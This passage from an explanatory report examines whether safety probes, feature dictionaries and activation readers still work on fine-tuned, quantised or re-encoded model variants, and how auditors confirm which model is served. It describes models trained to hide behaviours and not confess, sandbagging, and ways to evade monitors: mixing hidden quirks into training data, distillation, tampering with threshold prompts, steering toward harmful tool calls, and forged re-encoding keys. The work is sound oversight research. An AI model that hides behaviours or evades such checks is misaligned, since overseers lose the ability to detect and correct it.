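The two studies are consistent, because Duan's refusal probes were also trained on XSTest and were the most stable of the four types. Since Tsatsos tested this type of probe, we shouldn't expect the same result for a privacy probe.

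Training probes on XSTest doesn't guarantee that they will keep working after fine-tuning either. Bakker and Louizos trained ordinary probes on XSTest, then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to refuse, using only 256 or 512 examples. The probes' AUC fell by about 5 to 10 points on a 100-point scale, while their angle-based probes lost less. In Duan's repair tests, the XSTest probes lost a median of 1 point or less after fine-tuning. The reason for the difference is unclear.

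Neither the amount of fine-tuning nor the angle by which a direction rotates is a good guide to the damage. Tsatsos originally planned to include models trained further by reinforcement learning alone, but left them out because their activations were almost identical to the base models'. The largest rotations came with AUC changes between −0.011 and +0.010, and directions unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts.

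### Repairing probes without labels

When a probe fails on a fine-tuned variant, the first question is whether the variant has lost the relevant information or only moved it. Duan retrained probes on the changed models in 42 cases, and the median probe recovered 98% of the lost AUC, so the information was nearly always still there.

Realignment maps the variant's activations back to the reference model's and, unlike retraining a probe, doesn't need labelled prompts. One map works for every probe that reads the same layer, so a company with twenty probes on a layer can fit one map per variant instead of retraining all twenty.

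Duan tried this in 216 further tests. The probe didn't need repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired it in all of the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. Repair was needed in 51 of the 54 tests of privacy probes but only 9 of the 54 tests of refusal probes.

That standard is lenient. A probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.69 would pass if realignment brought it back to 0.71. The actual results were much better than required, at least for the two types of probe that most needed realignment. Privacy probes recovered to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before fine-tuning, and probes for harmful requests recovered to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951.

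Two controls suggest that the fitted maps reflect a real correspondence between the models. The probes performed much worse with a random rotation in place of the fitted map, and also with a map fitted to mismatched pairs.

Leask and Al Moubayed reach a compatible conclusion in *Probing by Analogy*. They rewrite a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten of the model's own activations. Rotating, stretching or shifting the whole activation space doesn't change a probe in this form. Leask and Al Moubayed used these probes to find that such a simple transformation is sometimes part of the reason a probe works poorly on a fine-tuned model, and that fine-tuning rearranges the activations less than other methods suggest.

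A company with thousands of variants may not want to recheck every probe on each one, so Duan trained a model to predict which probes would get worse. The model used only facts available before anyone tests the variant, such as the type of update, the layer, and how far apart the probe's two classes were. For types of update not seen in training, its ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the true one, compared with 0.58 for the best simple table of averages. An operator who could recheck only 30% of the probes would find up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops by using the model's predictions than by using the simpler methods.

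The advantage almost disappeared (0.67 against 0.64) for a model that was not in the training data. The study included only two models, so there was little to learn from. As Duan says, an operator can use the predictions to decide where to look first, but not to certify that a probe still works.

### A stable AUC can hide a broken threshold

As in the sourdough example, a change to the model can move scores across the threshold without changing their order. AUC would stay the same because it measures only the order.

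Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 for harmless prompts and mean 3 for harmful ones, both with standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts and 75% of the harmful ones. The table shows what happens if fine-tuning changes the scores and the operator keeps the same threshold.

| Change to the scores | AUC | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged after resetting the threshold to 1% |
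|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1% | 75% | 75% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 0.98 | 9.2% | 95% | 75% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 37% | 75% |
| Harmless scores spread out by half | 0.95 | 6.0% | 75% | 31% |

A uniform shift in the scores doesn't change the AUC, and a new threshold fully restores the probe's performance. In the last row, the scores for harmful and harmless prompts overlap more than before. A new threshold brings the false alarm rate back to 1%, but the probe then misses most harmful prompts.

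Shire and Kim (2026) looked for such changes in real models in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. In each of 18 tests, covering 16 updates, they trained a probe on a public model, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied the probe and threshold unchanged to a later version of the model. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. No probe's AUC changed by more than 0.006, and all 18 would have passed Duan's criteria.

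The false-positive rate rose most when the chat version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version, from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell from 0.917 to 0.911. On a service with ten million harmless prompts a day, false alarms would rise from about 100,000 to 1.5 million. The probe also caught more of the harmful prompts, 79% instead of 40% (second row of the table).

An operator would probably notice a flood of false alarms. A probe that misses more harmful prompts is easier to overlook, and the operator might even be pleased to see fewer alarms. When Mistral's second chat model replaced its first, the probe's false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value, but the share of harmful prompts it caught also fell, from 74% to 37%. The AUC fell only slightly, from 0.978 to 0.973.

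Shire and Kim found that changes in the average and spread of the harmless scores explain most of the damage. In their second group of tests, these two changes together accounted for the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cases. The change in the average alone did so in only 73% of cases, so real updates often shift the scores and change their spread.

Eight of the eleven large changes came from the first nine tests, nearly all of which replaced a base model with its chat version. The other three came from the remaining nine tests, which mostly updated models that already had chat training. A company's customer variants usually start from a chat model, so they may have more in common with the second group. But the researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so earlier chat training may not explain the difference. *The Base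 Case* (2026), an anonymous conference submission that Shire and Kim cite, also found that thresholds drift less when the starting model already has chat training.

In a separate experiment, closer to what a customer does, Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral base model with LoRA on different data. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target with examples about safety and 1.6 times with general instructions. Longer training didn't make the damage worse. Each figure comes from a single training run, but even a very short fine-tune can evidently make a threshold unusable.

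The extra false alarms tend to come from legitimate questions that sound alarming. After Mistral's base model was updated to its chat version, a probe at one middle layer went from flagging 5% of XSTest's safe prompts to flagging 48%. Tsatsos found a smaller increase on another set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. At their default thresholds, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. If a security company or a hospital fine-tunes a model for its own staff, most of their prompts may be of this kind.

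### Resetting the threshold or realigning

Resetting the threshold is the simpler fix. The operator runs a stored set of harmless prompts through the variant, sorts the probe's scores, and sets the threshold so that the probe flags the intended share of the prompts. With 1,000 prompts and a target of 1%, the threshold is around the tenth-highest score.

In the first group of nine tests, setting a new threshold brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. A new threshold doesn't always restore detection, however. After the Mistral update with the largest rise, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts with the new threshold, compared with 40% before the update. In most of the other tests, the probe caught about as many as before, or more.

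Realignment did worse at keeping the false-positive rate on target. Shire and Kim tried it in 27 tests, nine of them on models they had fine-tuned themselves, and kept the old threshold. The AUC stayed high throughout, but the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests when they fitted the map by regression, and in 13 when they allowed only a rotation. The test was a little unfair to realignment because the AUC had hardly fallen, leaving little to repair.

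| | Resetting the threshold | Realignment |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | The variant's scores on harmless prompts | Both models' activations on the same prompts |
| Access to the reference model | Not needed | Needed, unless the developer stored its activations |
| False-positive rate | Returns to its target | Often stays off target |
| AUC | Doesn't change | Usually recovers |

A sensible procedure is to measure both the AUC and the false-positive rate, realign if the AUC has fallen, and then reset the threshold either way. The false-positive rate is also the better warning sign. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, Shire and Kim counted how many stored harmless prompts the probe flagged before and after each update. Comparing the counts identified 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, while checking the AUC identified 2%. The comparison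 also correctly passed 89% of the remaining cases.

In Varshney's tests on artificial scores, a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large uniform shift, but only 17% to 37% when the signal had weakened relative to the noise. An operator should therefore know which kind of damage they are repairing. They can find out by plotting the variant's scores against the reference model's for the same prompts. A pure shift moves the whole line up or down, while a weaker signal flattens it.

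General measures of how similar two models are can't replace these checks. After an update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, a standard similarity score between the two models was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer, but the probe's false-positive rate tripled. In Tsatsos's tests, the probes still worked even though the safety direction rotated by up to 35 degrees.

Realignment may also be less reliable than Duan's perfect record suggests. Shire and Kim describe another anonymous submission, *Fighting the Drift* (2026), which followed two models through several stages of training. Realignment closed much of the gap between the frozen probe and a retrained one, but in some cases it left a large gap, and in others it made the probe worse than it was without realignment.

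The compute r needed to repair one probe for one variant is therefore small. For 1,000 variants, resetting thresholds on 1,000 prompts each takes a million short runs, a tenth of the daily traffic in the example above. But a busy service needs a false-positive rate far below 1%. At a target of 0.1%, only about one of the 1,000 prompts would be above the threshold, so where the threshold falls would depend largely on luck. To have ten prompts above it, as at 1%, the operator would need 10,000 prompts for each variant, or ten million runs in total.

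The stored prompts must also resemble the traffic on which the operator first set the threshold. The operator has to protect them from tampering, since a few planted items can push the new threshold much too high. Shire and Kim also found that someone who controls an update can sometimes make a probe worse at detecting one category of harm without much change to its AUC or overall false-positive rate. A test on secret labelled examples from that category did detect the weakening.

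### Probes that fail on new data

The failures described so far come from changing only the model. Probes also fail on an unchanged model when the prompts change, and the losses can be larger.

Tsatsos tested the XSTest probes on OR-Bench, which contains toxic requests and harmless ones that merely sound toxic. On the same four base models, their AUC was 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest but only 0.67 to 0.84 on OR-Bench. By comparison, moving a probe to a different model never lowered its AUC by more than 0.015 on either set of prompts. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught between 19% and 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

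One likely reason is that probes partly respond to wording. For comparison, Tsatsos trained a simple classifier using only the characters of each prompt. Its AUC was 0.73 on XSTest, far below the probes, and 0.64 on OR-Bench, where the probe for Llama-3.1-8B was only 0.03 better.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* supports the same conclusion. The researchers tested probes meant to detect bias, flattery and *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming). When they removed text that gave the behaviour away, such as the system prompt or the model's written reasoning, the probes' AUC fell by 8 to 38 points. They also trained models to behave in these ways without mentioning it. On these models, the AUC for sandbagging was 0.51, which is no better than guessing, compared with 0.89 on the unfiltered text.

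The Gemini team's plain probe, which missed 99% of attacks inside very long prompts, was another failure of this kind.

The two problems often occur together. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on contracts will also send it prompts about contracts, and the original probe's training data may not have included any. If the probe then performs badly, the operator can find the cause by running the firm's prompts through the reference model as well. Suppose the AUC is 0.95 on the original test prompts, 0.80 on the firm's prompts with the reference model, and 0.78 on the same prompts with the firm's variant. Fine-tuning accounts for only 0.02 of the 0.17 drop. Realignment makes the variant's activations resemble the reference model's, so it could recover about that much. Recovering the other 0.15 requires new training data.

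This also limits what an auditor can conclude from a successful repair. Duan's realigned privacy probes returned to their previous best AUC of about 0.86, but they were tested on the kind of text they were trained on. That result doesn't show how well they would work on a customer's emails.

### What small open models leave untested

The largest models tested have 7 billion parameters (Duan), 9 billion (Shire and Kim) and 32 billion (Tsatsos). Leading commercial models are probably far larger, and nobody has published similar tests on them. Probes may well hold up better on larger models. In Bakker and Louizos's experiments, quantisation lowered the AUC of ordinary probes by 2 to 4 points on a 3-billion-parameter model and by at most 0.3 on a 7-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuning also did less damage to probes on the larger model, but two sizes of one model family aren't enough to establish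 a trend.

The fine-tunes in these experiments were also mostly small. Duan and Shire and Kim both used modest LoRA adapters, one at a time. A large customer might retrain all the weights on millions of documents, quantise the result, and update it every month. Nobody knows whether the damage to a probe builds up over successive updates, or whether a map fitted after the first update would still be useful after the fifth.

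Most of the probes were simpler than those that companies use. Google, for example, searched through thousands of designs before choosing its probe for Gemini, and that design may react differently when the model changes. A little evidence suggests that the problem isn't confined to linear probes. When Shire and Kim replaced their linear probe with a small neural network, the false-positive rate still at least doubled in seven of nine tests, compared with eight for the linear probe.

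None of these studies tested copies that a developer had deliberately trained to be vulnerable to different attacks. Such training might leave a probe's direction unchanged, as ordinary quantisation does, or change it more than any customer's fine-tuning. The same methods would work for checking, but there are no results yet on how often the repairs would succeed.

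## Do feature dictionaries and activation readers work on altered copies?

Both kinds of tool often work on a fine-tuned copy without retraining. A feature dictionary can usually reconstruct the copy's activations, but different features become active, so their old descriptions may mislead an auditor. Activation readers have uncovered secrets in fine-tuned models they were not trained on. In one study, training a reader on the altered copy made the reader worse.

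Re-encoding causes little trouble for feature dictionaries and activation readers, because anyone who has the key can rotate a variant's activations back before passing them to either tool. This doesn't work for fine-tuned variants, because no key can undo fine-tuning.

### How a dictionary splits an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths z, and a decoder, which turns that list back into an approximate activation x̂:

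z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts W, D, b and c over a huge number of activations to make this total as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + α × (sum of the strengths)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes using many features, and α sets the balance between the two. Some designs drop the second term and keep only the strongest features, such as the top 100. Afterward, people or language models describe each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

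Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, b is zero, and the dictionary contains the features "French" (1, 0), "cooking" (0, 1) and "French cooking" (0.6, 0.8). A soufflé recipe produces the activation (3, 4). The decoder can build it as 3 × French + 4 × cooking or as 5 × French cooking. Both are exact, but the strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so training favours the single feature.

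To reuse this dictionary on a variant, an auditor keeps its weights fixed and feeds it the variant's activations. Suppose fine-tuning has moved the soufflé activation to (4, 3). The "French cooking" feature alone, at its best strength of 4.8, gives (2.88, 3.84) and leaves about 8% of the activation's squared length unexplained. The separate "French" and "cooking" features together would still reconstruct it exactly. The auditor therefore sees either a worse reconstruction or a different set of features for the same recipe.

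### Reusing a dictionary after fine-tuning

Early experiments in 2024 suggested that a dictionary trained on one version of a model can work on another. Researchers trained a dictionary on each of the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B, then swapped them. They scored each dictionary by replacing the model's activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting text. The chat model's normal loss was 1.70, where lower is better. It rose to 10.37 with all activations at that layer set to zero, and to 1.80 with the base dictionary's reconstructions. The base dictionary therefore recovered (10.37 − 1.80) / (10.37 − 1.70) = 98.85% of the loss, compared with 99.01% for the chat model's own dictionary.

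This score is high for almost any dictionary, because its baseline is a model with a zeroed layer, which predicts text very badly. The share of variance explained fell further, from 69.2% with the chat model's own dictionary to 60.9% with the base one. Both figures exclude unusually large activations, which make up less than 1% of the total and occur mostly at the start of a text. The base dictionary reconstructed these very badly, but training it on 5 million more tokens, after the original 800 million, largely fixed this. On Gemma v1 2B, the base dictionary did not transfer to the chat model, probably because the two models differ unusually much.

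*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Switching from ordinary text to chats raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3%. As with probes, changing the kind of input did more damage than changing the model.

Galichin and colleagues then looked at the tokens for which the two models' activations differed most, about 13% to 17% of the total. The dictionaries still reconstructed the chat model's activations fairly well, but the active features had changed. The dictionaries keep 100 features active on each token and, judging by the reported overlap, only about 18 to 67 of these were active in both models. The researchers call this *feature drift*, meaning that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate and adds few new ones.

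Drift is a problem for anyone who relies on a catalogue of features. In Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues picked the 64 features that responded most specifically to harmful requests in the chat model. When they combined these features into a single direction and removed it from the activations, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. When they picked 64 features the same way in the base model, only five were the same, and removing the resulting direction left about 70% of responses safe. An auditor who had looked for refusal features this way in the base model would have missed 59 of the 64 found in the chat model.

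Drift can also be large when the activations seem barely changed. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on four tasks and used a published dictionary made for the original model. The table compares each fine-tuned model with the original at a late layer. A value of 1 means identical.

| Fine-tuning task | Training examples | Similarity of activations | Similarity of feature strengths |
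|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

One likely reason for the gap is that activations share a large constant part. The activations (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 because both contain the 10. The encoder first subtracts a constant b. If b is (10, 0, 0), the remainders are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0. Features also switch on only above a threshold, so a small change in the activation can turn one on or off. A high similarity between two models' activations is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary's descriptions still apply.

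Some fine-tuning ruins the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that a dictionary trained on CLIP, a model that links images with text, "effectively collapses" on a fine-tuned version. The researchers prevented this by adding a penalty during fine-tuning that kept the new activations close to the original ones. A developer who fine-tunes models for customers could do the same, although the penalty might limit what customers can teach their models. It could also help a jailbreak written for one customer's model work on others, because Angell and colleagues found that language models with similar activations are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.

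### Two dictionaries for the same model

Dictionaries can differ even if nobody has altered the model. In the soufflé example, one training run might learn "French cooking" as a single feature, while another learns only "French" and "cooking". Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation, and the reconstruction error doesn't show which is right.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features from different dictionaries are interchangeable in image models. Li trained five dictionaries on the same layer from different random seeds and paired the features whose directions agreed best. Li then removed a feature and its partner separately from the model's activations and compared the effects on the model's output. The effects were nearly the same for 12% to 70% of the pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair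 passed this test when Li shuffled the partners, so the matches are real, but in some settings most matched features can't replace each other. The figures may differ for language models.

If a company trains a new dictionary from scratch for each of 1,000 variants, the features will differ partly because the variants differ and partly because the training runs do, and an auditor will struggle to separate the two. Adapting the reference model's dictionary avoids a new random start and, in the Mistral experiment, took less than 1% of the original training. The same approach can work for variants of another size. Chen and colleagues used their maps between language models to transfer a small model's dictionary to a larger one, and starting from that dictionary reduced the training needed by up to 50%. The auditor would still have to recheck the feature descriptions, because adaptation repairs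 the dictionary's reconstruction of activations but doesn't stop its features from drifting.

### Readers that describe activations in words

An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained one by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study on about a million questions with known answers. Some were about the instructions the model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about the text (such as whether a review is positive), and some were about which words came just before or after the activation.

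To use the oracle, an auditor runs the suspect model on a prompt and saves its activations. The auditor then writes a question for the oracle with a placeholder for each saved activation. At each placeholder, after the oracle's second layer, a saved activation v changes the oracle's own activation h to

h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The oracle then answers in ordinary language. Because v is divided by its length, making all of a variant's activations 10% longer has no effect, but changing their direction does. The oracle learns directions only from the reference model.

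The *natural language autoencoder* of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can be trained without questions that have known answers. One part describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the first part when the second succeeds. After training, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had misidentified the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in Russian.

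The descriptions can include false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description may name a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens.

### Can an unchanged reader find a secret?

The standard test uses models fine-tuned to play a version of the game Taboo. Each model gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never uses the word itself. The word isn't in the prompt, so an activation reader can't find it by repeating the prompt.

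Karvonen and colleagues applied an oracle trained only on the original Gemma-2-9B to 20 such models. It identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to follow coded instructions without revealing that it was doing so, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. Ordinary prompting tricks worked better than the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tasks.

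Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with natural language autoencoders in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They fine-tuned four open models (7 to 70 billion parameters) to hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow", and left the readers unchanged. In these 12 variants, the secret word appeared in the reader's description at 14% to 27% of token positions.

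The control is convincing. The three variants of each model received the same prompts. At positions where the text was identical, the reader named the variant's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another variant's word at most 2.8% of the time, so the word must have come from the activations.

Naming the word at 14% of positions is useful because an auditor can read many positions. If each position independently had a 14% chance of naming the word, an auditor who read 20 positions would see it at least once 95% of the time. However, neighbouring positions aren't independent, and an auditor who doesn't know the secret has to pick it out from the other words in the descriptions. Reading every position is also slow, because each description takes about 130 tokens to write. On three of four datasets, Torrielli and colleagues kept about 96% of the success rate by reading only the 5% of positions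 that looked most promising from the layout of the chat.

All these variants used LoRA adapters, and their secrets were single common words such as "moon". A customer who retrains every weight may change the activations much more, and a hidden goal may be harder to put into words.

### Training a reader on the variant can backfire

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) tested whether training a reader on a variant's own activations improves it, using Taboo variants of Qwen3-8B and five secret words. The table shows the results for variants that were trained only on the game and would give hints.

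| Activations used to train the reader | Named the exact word | Named it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Variant with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| Variant with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

The reader trained on the matching variant did worst, even though a linear probe could still find the secret word in the reader's own activations. This is plausibly because the word was present in every activation the reader trained on, whatever the question, and never helped to answer any of them, so the reader learned not to use it. The differences between readers were smaller on variants trained to refuse all questions about the secret, where every reader did worse.

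A hidden behaviour that affects all of a variant's activations could create the same blind spot, and auditors would be looking for that kind of behaviour. An auditor who retrains a reader should therefore keep the original and compare the two readers' outputs.

The 94% here is hard to compare with the 21% in Karvonen and colleagues' test. Their Taboo models were trained on data that was 90% ordinary chat, while the models here were trained on no ordinary chat. The two tests also used different models and prompts.

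For now, reusing a reader is safer and takes less compute than training a new one for each variant. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle in 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and in 90 for one with 70 billion. Training one for each of 1,000 variants of the larger model would take 90,000 GPU-hours, while reusing an unchanged reader would take no additional training.

According to Lindsey, tools that translate activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. False details in the text do less harm in an audit, where people can check each lead by other means, than in a monitor that must immediately block or allow a request.

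### Carrying a steering direction to a larger model

Developers can also change what a model does by *steering* it, which means adding a fixed direction to its activations while it runs, for example to make it refuse more often. A company that sells a small and a large model might want to find such a direction once and use it in both.

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, studied directions linked to harmful tool calls, such as a request to a recruitment system to reject applicants from poor neighbourhoods. They ran the same harmless prompts through a small model and a larger relative and fitted a linear map W between the activations. If d is the direction in the small model, the direction in the large one is

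Wd / ‖Wd‖

A map carried directions from one model to another in three pairs, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B to a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The map needs no harmful examples, but the researchers still had to choose a layer and steering strength for each large model. Repairing a probe is similar, because realignment restores the direction but the operator still has to set a new threshold.

Steering by subtracting the direction is meant to prevent harmful tool calls, but adding the direction encourages them. In one example, a Ministral model with 14 billion parameters refused to screen out applicants from public schools and low-income areas. After Bonás and colleagues added a direction found in the 8-billion-parameter version, the larger model proposed the tool call. An attacker who can edit a variant's activations could therefore reuse a direction found on a smaller model.

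*PRISM* also used 4-bit copies, but only to find which prompts led to harmful calls. Bonás and colleagues then calculated the steering direction from the 16-bit model's activations and applied it to the 16-bit model, so the paper doesn't show whether a direction still works after quantisation. In the 16-bit models, the directions did reduce harmful calls. In Llama-3.1-8B, one built from prompts in five languages cut them by 22 percentage points in Arabic, which wasn't among the five.

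### Subtracting the reference model

A variant can be easier to audit than a model with no known relatives, because the auditor can compare it with the reference model. This is called *model diffing*. In its simplest form, the auditor runs the same prompt through both models and subtracts:

Δ(x) = φ′(x) − φ(x)

Suppose a question about the weather produces the activations (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) in the reference model and (0.2, 0.9, 1.1) in a variant. Subtracting the first from the second gives (0, 0, 0.7). This removes what the two models share, including most of what they compute about the weather, and leaves what fine-tuning added.

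Karvonen and colleagues gave such differences to their oracles. They fine-tuned six models on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, mixed with ordinary chat. From the differences on harmless prompts, an oracle could identify the subject of the bad advice about as well as an earlier method that needed tuning for each task. Bersia and Gaintseva averaged the difference between a Taboo model and the original over many prompts, then converted it into words with the model's own output layer. The secret word ranked near the top when the model was giving hints.

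An auditor can also train a single dictionary, called a *crosscoder*, on both models at once, so that each feature has one direction in the reference model and another in the variant. This avoids having to match features from two separate training runs. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to study which concepts appear or change when a base model becomes a chat model.

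Subtraction needs both models' activations in the same coordinates, so the auditor has to undo any re-encoding first. A developer that automatically audits customers' fine-tuning jobs already has both models, but an outside auditor may not. Subtraction also hides any problem that the two models share, such as a hidden loyalty that was already in the reference model.

### How often do auditors find hidden behaviour?

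*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests auditing tools on 56 altered copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Each copy has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess, by one of two methods. An AI agent investigated each copy and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

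With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tools were black-box ones in which a second model wrote many varied prompts. When the target continued these prompts as plain text, without the usual chat format, the agent succeeded in 58.0% of audits.

White-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models that had learned from conversations, success stayed at about 34%. On models with the stronger training against confession, tools that had helped on easier models often made the agent do worse. Activation oracles were among the best white-box tools and beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Feature dictionaries gave little benefit on any type of model.

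Some tools failed here even though they produced useful evidence when tested separately. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent used these tools too little, couldn't tell the evidence from noise, or didn't turn it into a correct guess. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable model might get more out of the same tools.

The white-box tools in *AuditBench* examined the altered model on its own, so the benchmark doesn't test subtraction. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested it in *The Model Organism Lottery*, using models with about 1 billion parameters. They trained each model to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and adjusted them until nearly all the models with the same quirk showed it about equally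 often. Any difference in how easily a tool found the quirk should therefore come mainly from the training method.

Each tool compared a model with the one it came from. One was an activation oracle, one steered the model with the activation differences, and two turned those differences into words. Results varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the type of model. Two patterns were fairly consistent. Quirks were often harder to find when Szablewski and colleagues mixed them into the model's normal training data instead of adding them at the end. Quirks were much harder to find when a model had learned them by imitating the answers of another model that had them. The main results leave out sparse autoencoders because they gave so little useful signal.

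The first pattern makes sense if subtraction shows everything that training changed. A quirk makes up most of the difference when someone adds it to a finished model by training on a narrow set of examples, but only a small part when it is one piece of a long general training phase. Mixing ordinary chat into the fine-tuning data can also reduce the quirk's share.

The second pattern is a problem for companies that make variants by distillation. In Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' tests, training several models on one teacher's answers made them easier to break with the same attacks. If both results hold for larger models, distilled variants would share more weaknesses and be harder to audit.

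Customers typically fine-tune a finished model on narrow data, so their variants probably resemble the easier cases. But a customer who wants to hide something can mix in ordinary data or train the variant on another model's answers. If an auditor compares such a variant with its reference model and finds nothing suspicious, that is only weak evidence that nothing is hidden.

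## How can an auditor check which model is being served?

If the developer cooperates, an auditor can fairly easily check which model is being served. The developer can give the auditor the key to a re-encoded copy, and protected hardware can sign a statement of which weights produced an answer. Without that cooperation, the auditor can only compare outputs, which reveals broad changes but can easily miss a change that appears only on rare inputs. Even a perfect identity check is of little use if the developer built the model to pass the audit.

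### The file, the function and the answer

"This is the model we audited" can mean three different things:

- This file is the audited file.
- This variant computes the same function as the audited model.
- This answer came from this variant.

A server may hold the audited file but send customers answers from a smaller model. A server can also compute the same function as the audited model without holding the audited file, by running a re-encoded copy.

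A cryptographic hash is enough to check whether a deployed file is identical to the audited one. SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and nobody knows how to find two files with the same hash. The auditor publishes the hash of the audited file, and anyone who holds a deployed file can compute its hash and compare the two.

A hash mismatch, however, doesn't show how much the model has changed. The two-neuron network from the earlier re-encoding example has the weights 2, −1, 1, 1, 3, −1. After an engineer swaps its neurons, the file contains 1, 1, 2, −1, −1, 3. The outputs are the same, but the hash is completely different. It would be just as different if someone had changed the 3 to −3 and ruined the network. Saving the same weights in another file format also changes the hash.

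### Checking a re-encoded copy with the key

With the key, the auditor can undo the re-encoding and compare the result with the reference weights. They first need to check that the key is valid. A reordering must use every position exactly once, scaling factors must be positive, and a rotation matrix multiplied by its transpose must give the identity matrix.

The changes in neighbouring layers must also cancel. Suppose a dishonest developer multiplies the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 but leaves its outgoing weight at 3. For a = 1 and b = 1, the network now outputs 3 × 10 − 2 = 28 instead of 1. If the auditor accepts a separate key for each layer ("divide by 10" and "change nothing"), both layers match the reference. The auditor can catch the fraud by requiring one key for both layers. Dividing the incoming weights by 10 then means multiplying the outgoing weight by 10, which gives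 30 instead of the reference's 3.

If the engineer only reordered the weights, the restored file is identical to the reference and has the same hash. But rotation mixes weights together and leaves rounding errors. Suppose a model stores its weights to two decimal places, and two of them are (0.50, 0.25). Rotating them by 30 degrees gives (0.308, 0.467), which is stored as (0.31, 0.47). Rotating back gives (0.503, 0.252).

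The auditor can calculate the largest error that rounding could cause. Each stored number is off by at most 0.005, so the restored pair is at most about 0.007 away from the original. Here it is about 0.004 away. If someone had changed the 0.25 to 0.30 before the rotation, the discrepancy would be about 0.05, which is far too large to come from rounding.

A developer could still hide changes smaller than this limit, and small changes can do damage. One of the attacks used to test PARDEF did so by slightly changing a large share of the weights. To avoid this problem, the auditor can instead apply the key to the reference model with the developer's own re-encoding program, including its rounding, and hash the result. If the program always does the same operations in the same order, an honest file matches bit for bit, so the auditor doesn't need to allow for any error.

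When the operator serves a customer's fine-tune by applying a LoRA adapter at run time, the auditor can hash the original weights and the adapter separately. This confirms which model the customer started from, but the combined model still needs its own audit.

### Fingerprints that survive re-encoding

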